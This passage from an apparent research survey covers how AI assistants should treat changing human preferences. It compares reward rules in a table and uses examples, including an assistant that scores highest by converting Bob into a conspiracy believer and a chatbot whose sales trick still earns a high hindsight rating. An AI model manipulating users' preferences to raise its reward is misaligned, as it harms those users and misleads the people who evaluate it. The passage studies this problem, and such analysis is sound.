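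| Those they would have had without the assistant | The assistant can't help them develop better ones |
| Present ones, with no influence allowed | Little may be possible except doing nothing |
| Immediate reactions only | Clickbait still scores well |
| One chosen set, such as informed preferences | Somebody has to choose it |
| All the preferences they might come to have | The only acceptable choice may be doing nothing |

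The first rule fails in an example about Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one turns him into a believer and scores −100, but each further one scores +100 because he now wants it. After three steps the total is +100, so the assistant scores highest by converting him. Under the second rule, one step is enough to make converting him the highest-scoring choice.

Hindsight ratings use the person's later preferences, so they have the same weakness. Suppose the chatbot persuades the shopper that 8K is pointless, and the shopper buys an ordinary television and is still happy with it a year later. The later rating would be high whether the chatbot gave good advice or used a sales trick. Liang and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem because the required feature never changes. A longer simulation shows more of the harm done by bad advice, but it also gives the assistant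 more time to benefit from changing the person's preferences.

An assistance game like Laidlaw and colleagues' sets the goal at the start, which corresponds to the third rule. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this rule with Derek, who wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The assistant encourages him, and he becomes a poet and hates it. According to his original preferences, the assistant should still keep encouraging him. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preference change between rounds, but its assistant sees the actual reward after each round. This helps the assistant keep up with changes in the preference, but doesn't determine whether those changes are good.

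Carroll and colleagues propose the last rule in the table as a cautious option: the assistant may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. They admit that this rule often prevents the assistant from acting. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that assistants can't avoid influencing people and that some influence is welcome, as in education. They would let an assistant pursue the person's well-being within limits on how far it may shift their preferences or beliefs. The person should also endorse the result at the end, when comparing it with readily available alternatives. The endorsement condition alone would allow Bob's conversion, so the other limits would have to prevent it. Kanwal and Tran offer a mathematical sketch but no experiment, and someone would still have to set the limits.

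Informed preferences are the most attractive choice in principle because they are closest to what this field means by a user's interests. Helping people think before they answer can bring their stated preferences closer to informed ones. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide users through a conversation about their values, then builds a reward from what they say. However, the model's questions may also influence their answers.

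People's views change even without such guidance. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines unstable judgments about who should receive a donated kidney and argues that a developer needs to know why a judgment changed before deciding whether to follow it. The same applies to Alice's request for fast food. Her doctor may have told her that she no longer needs the diet, or the assistant may have spent months telling her not to worry.
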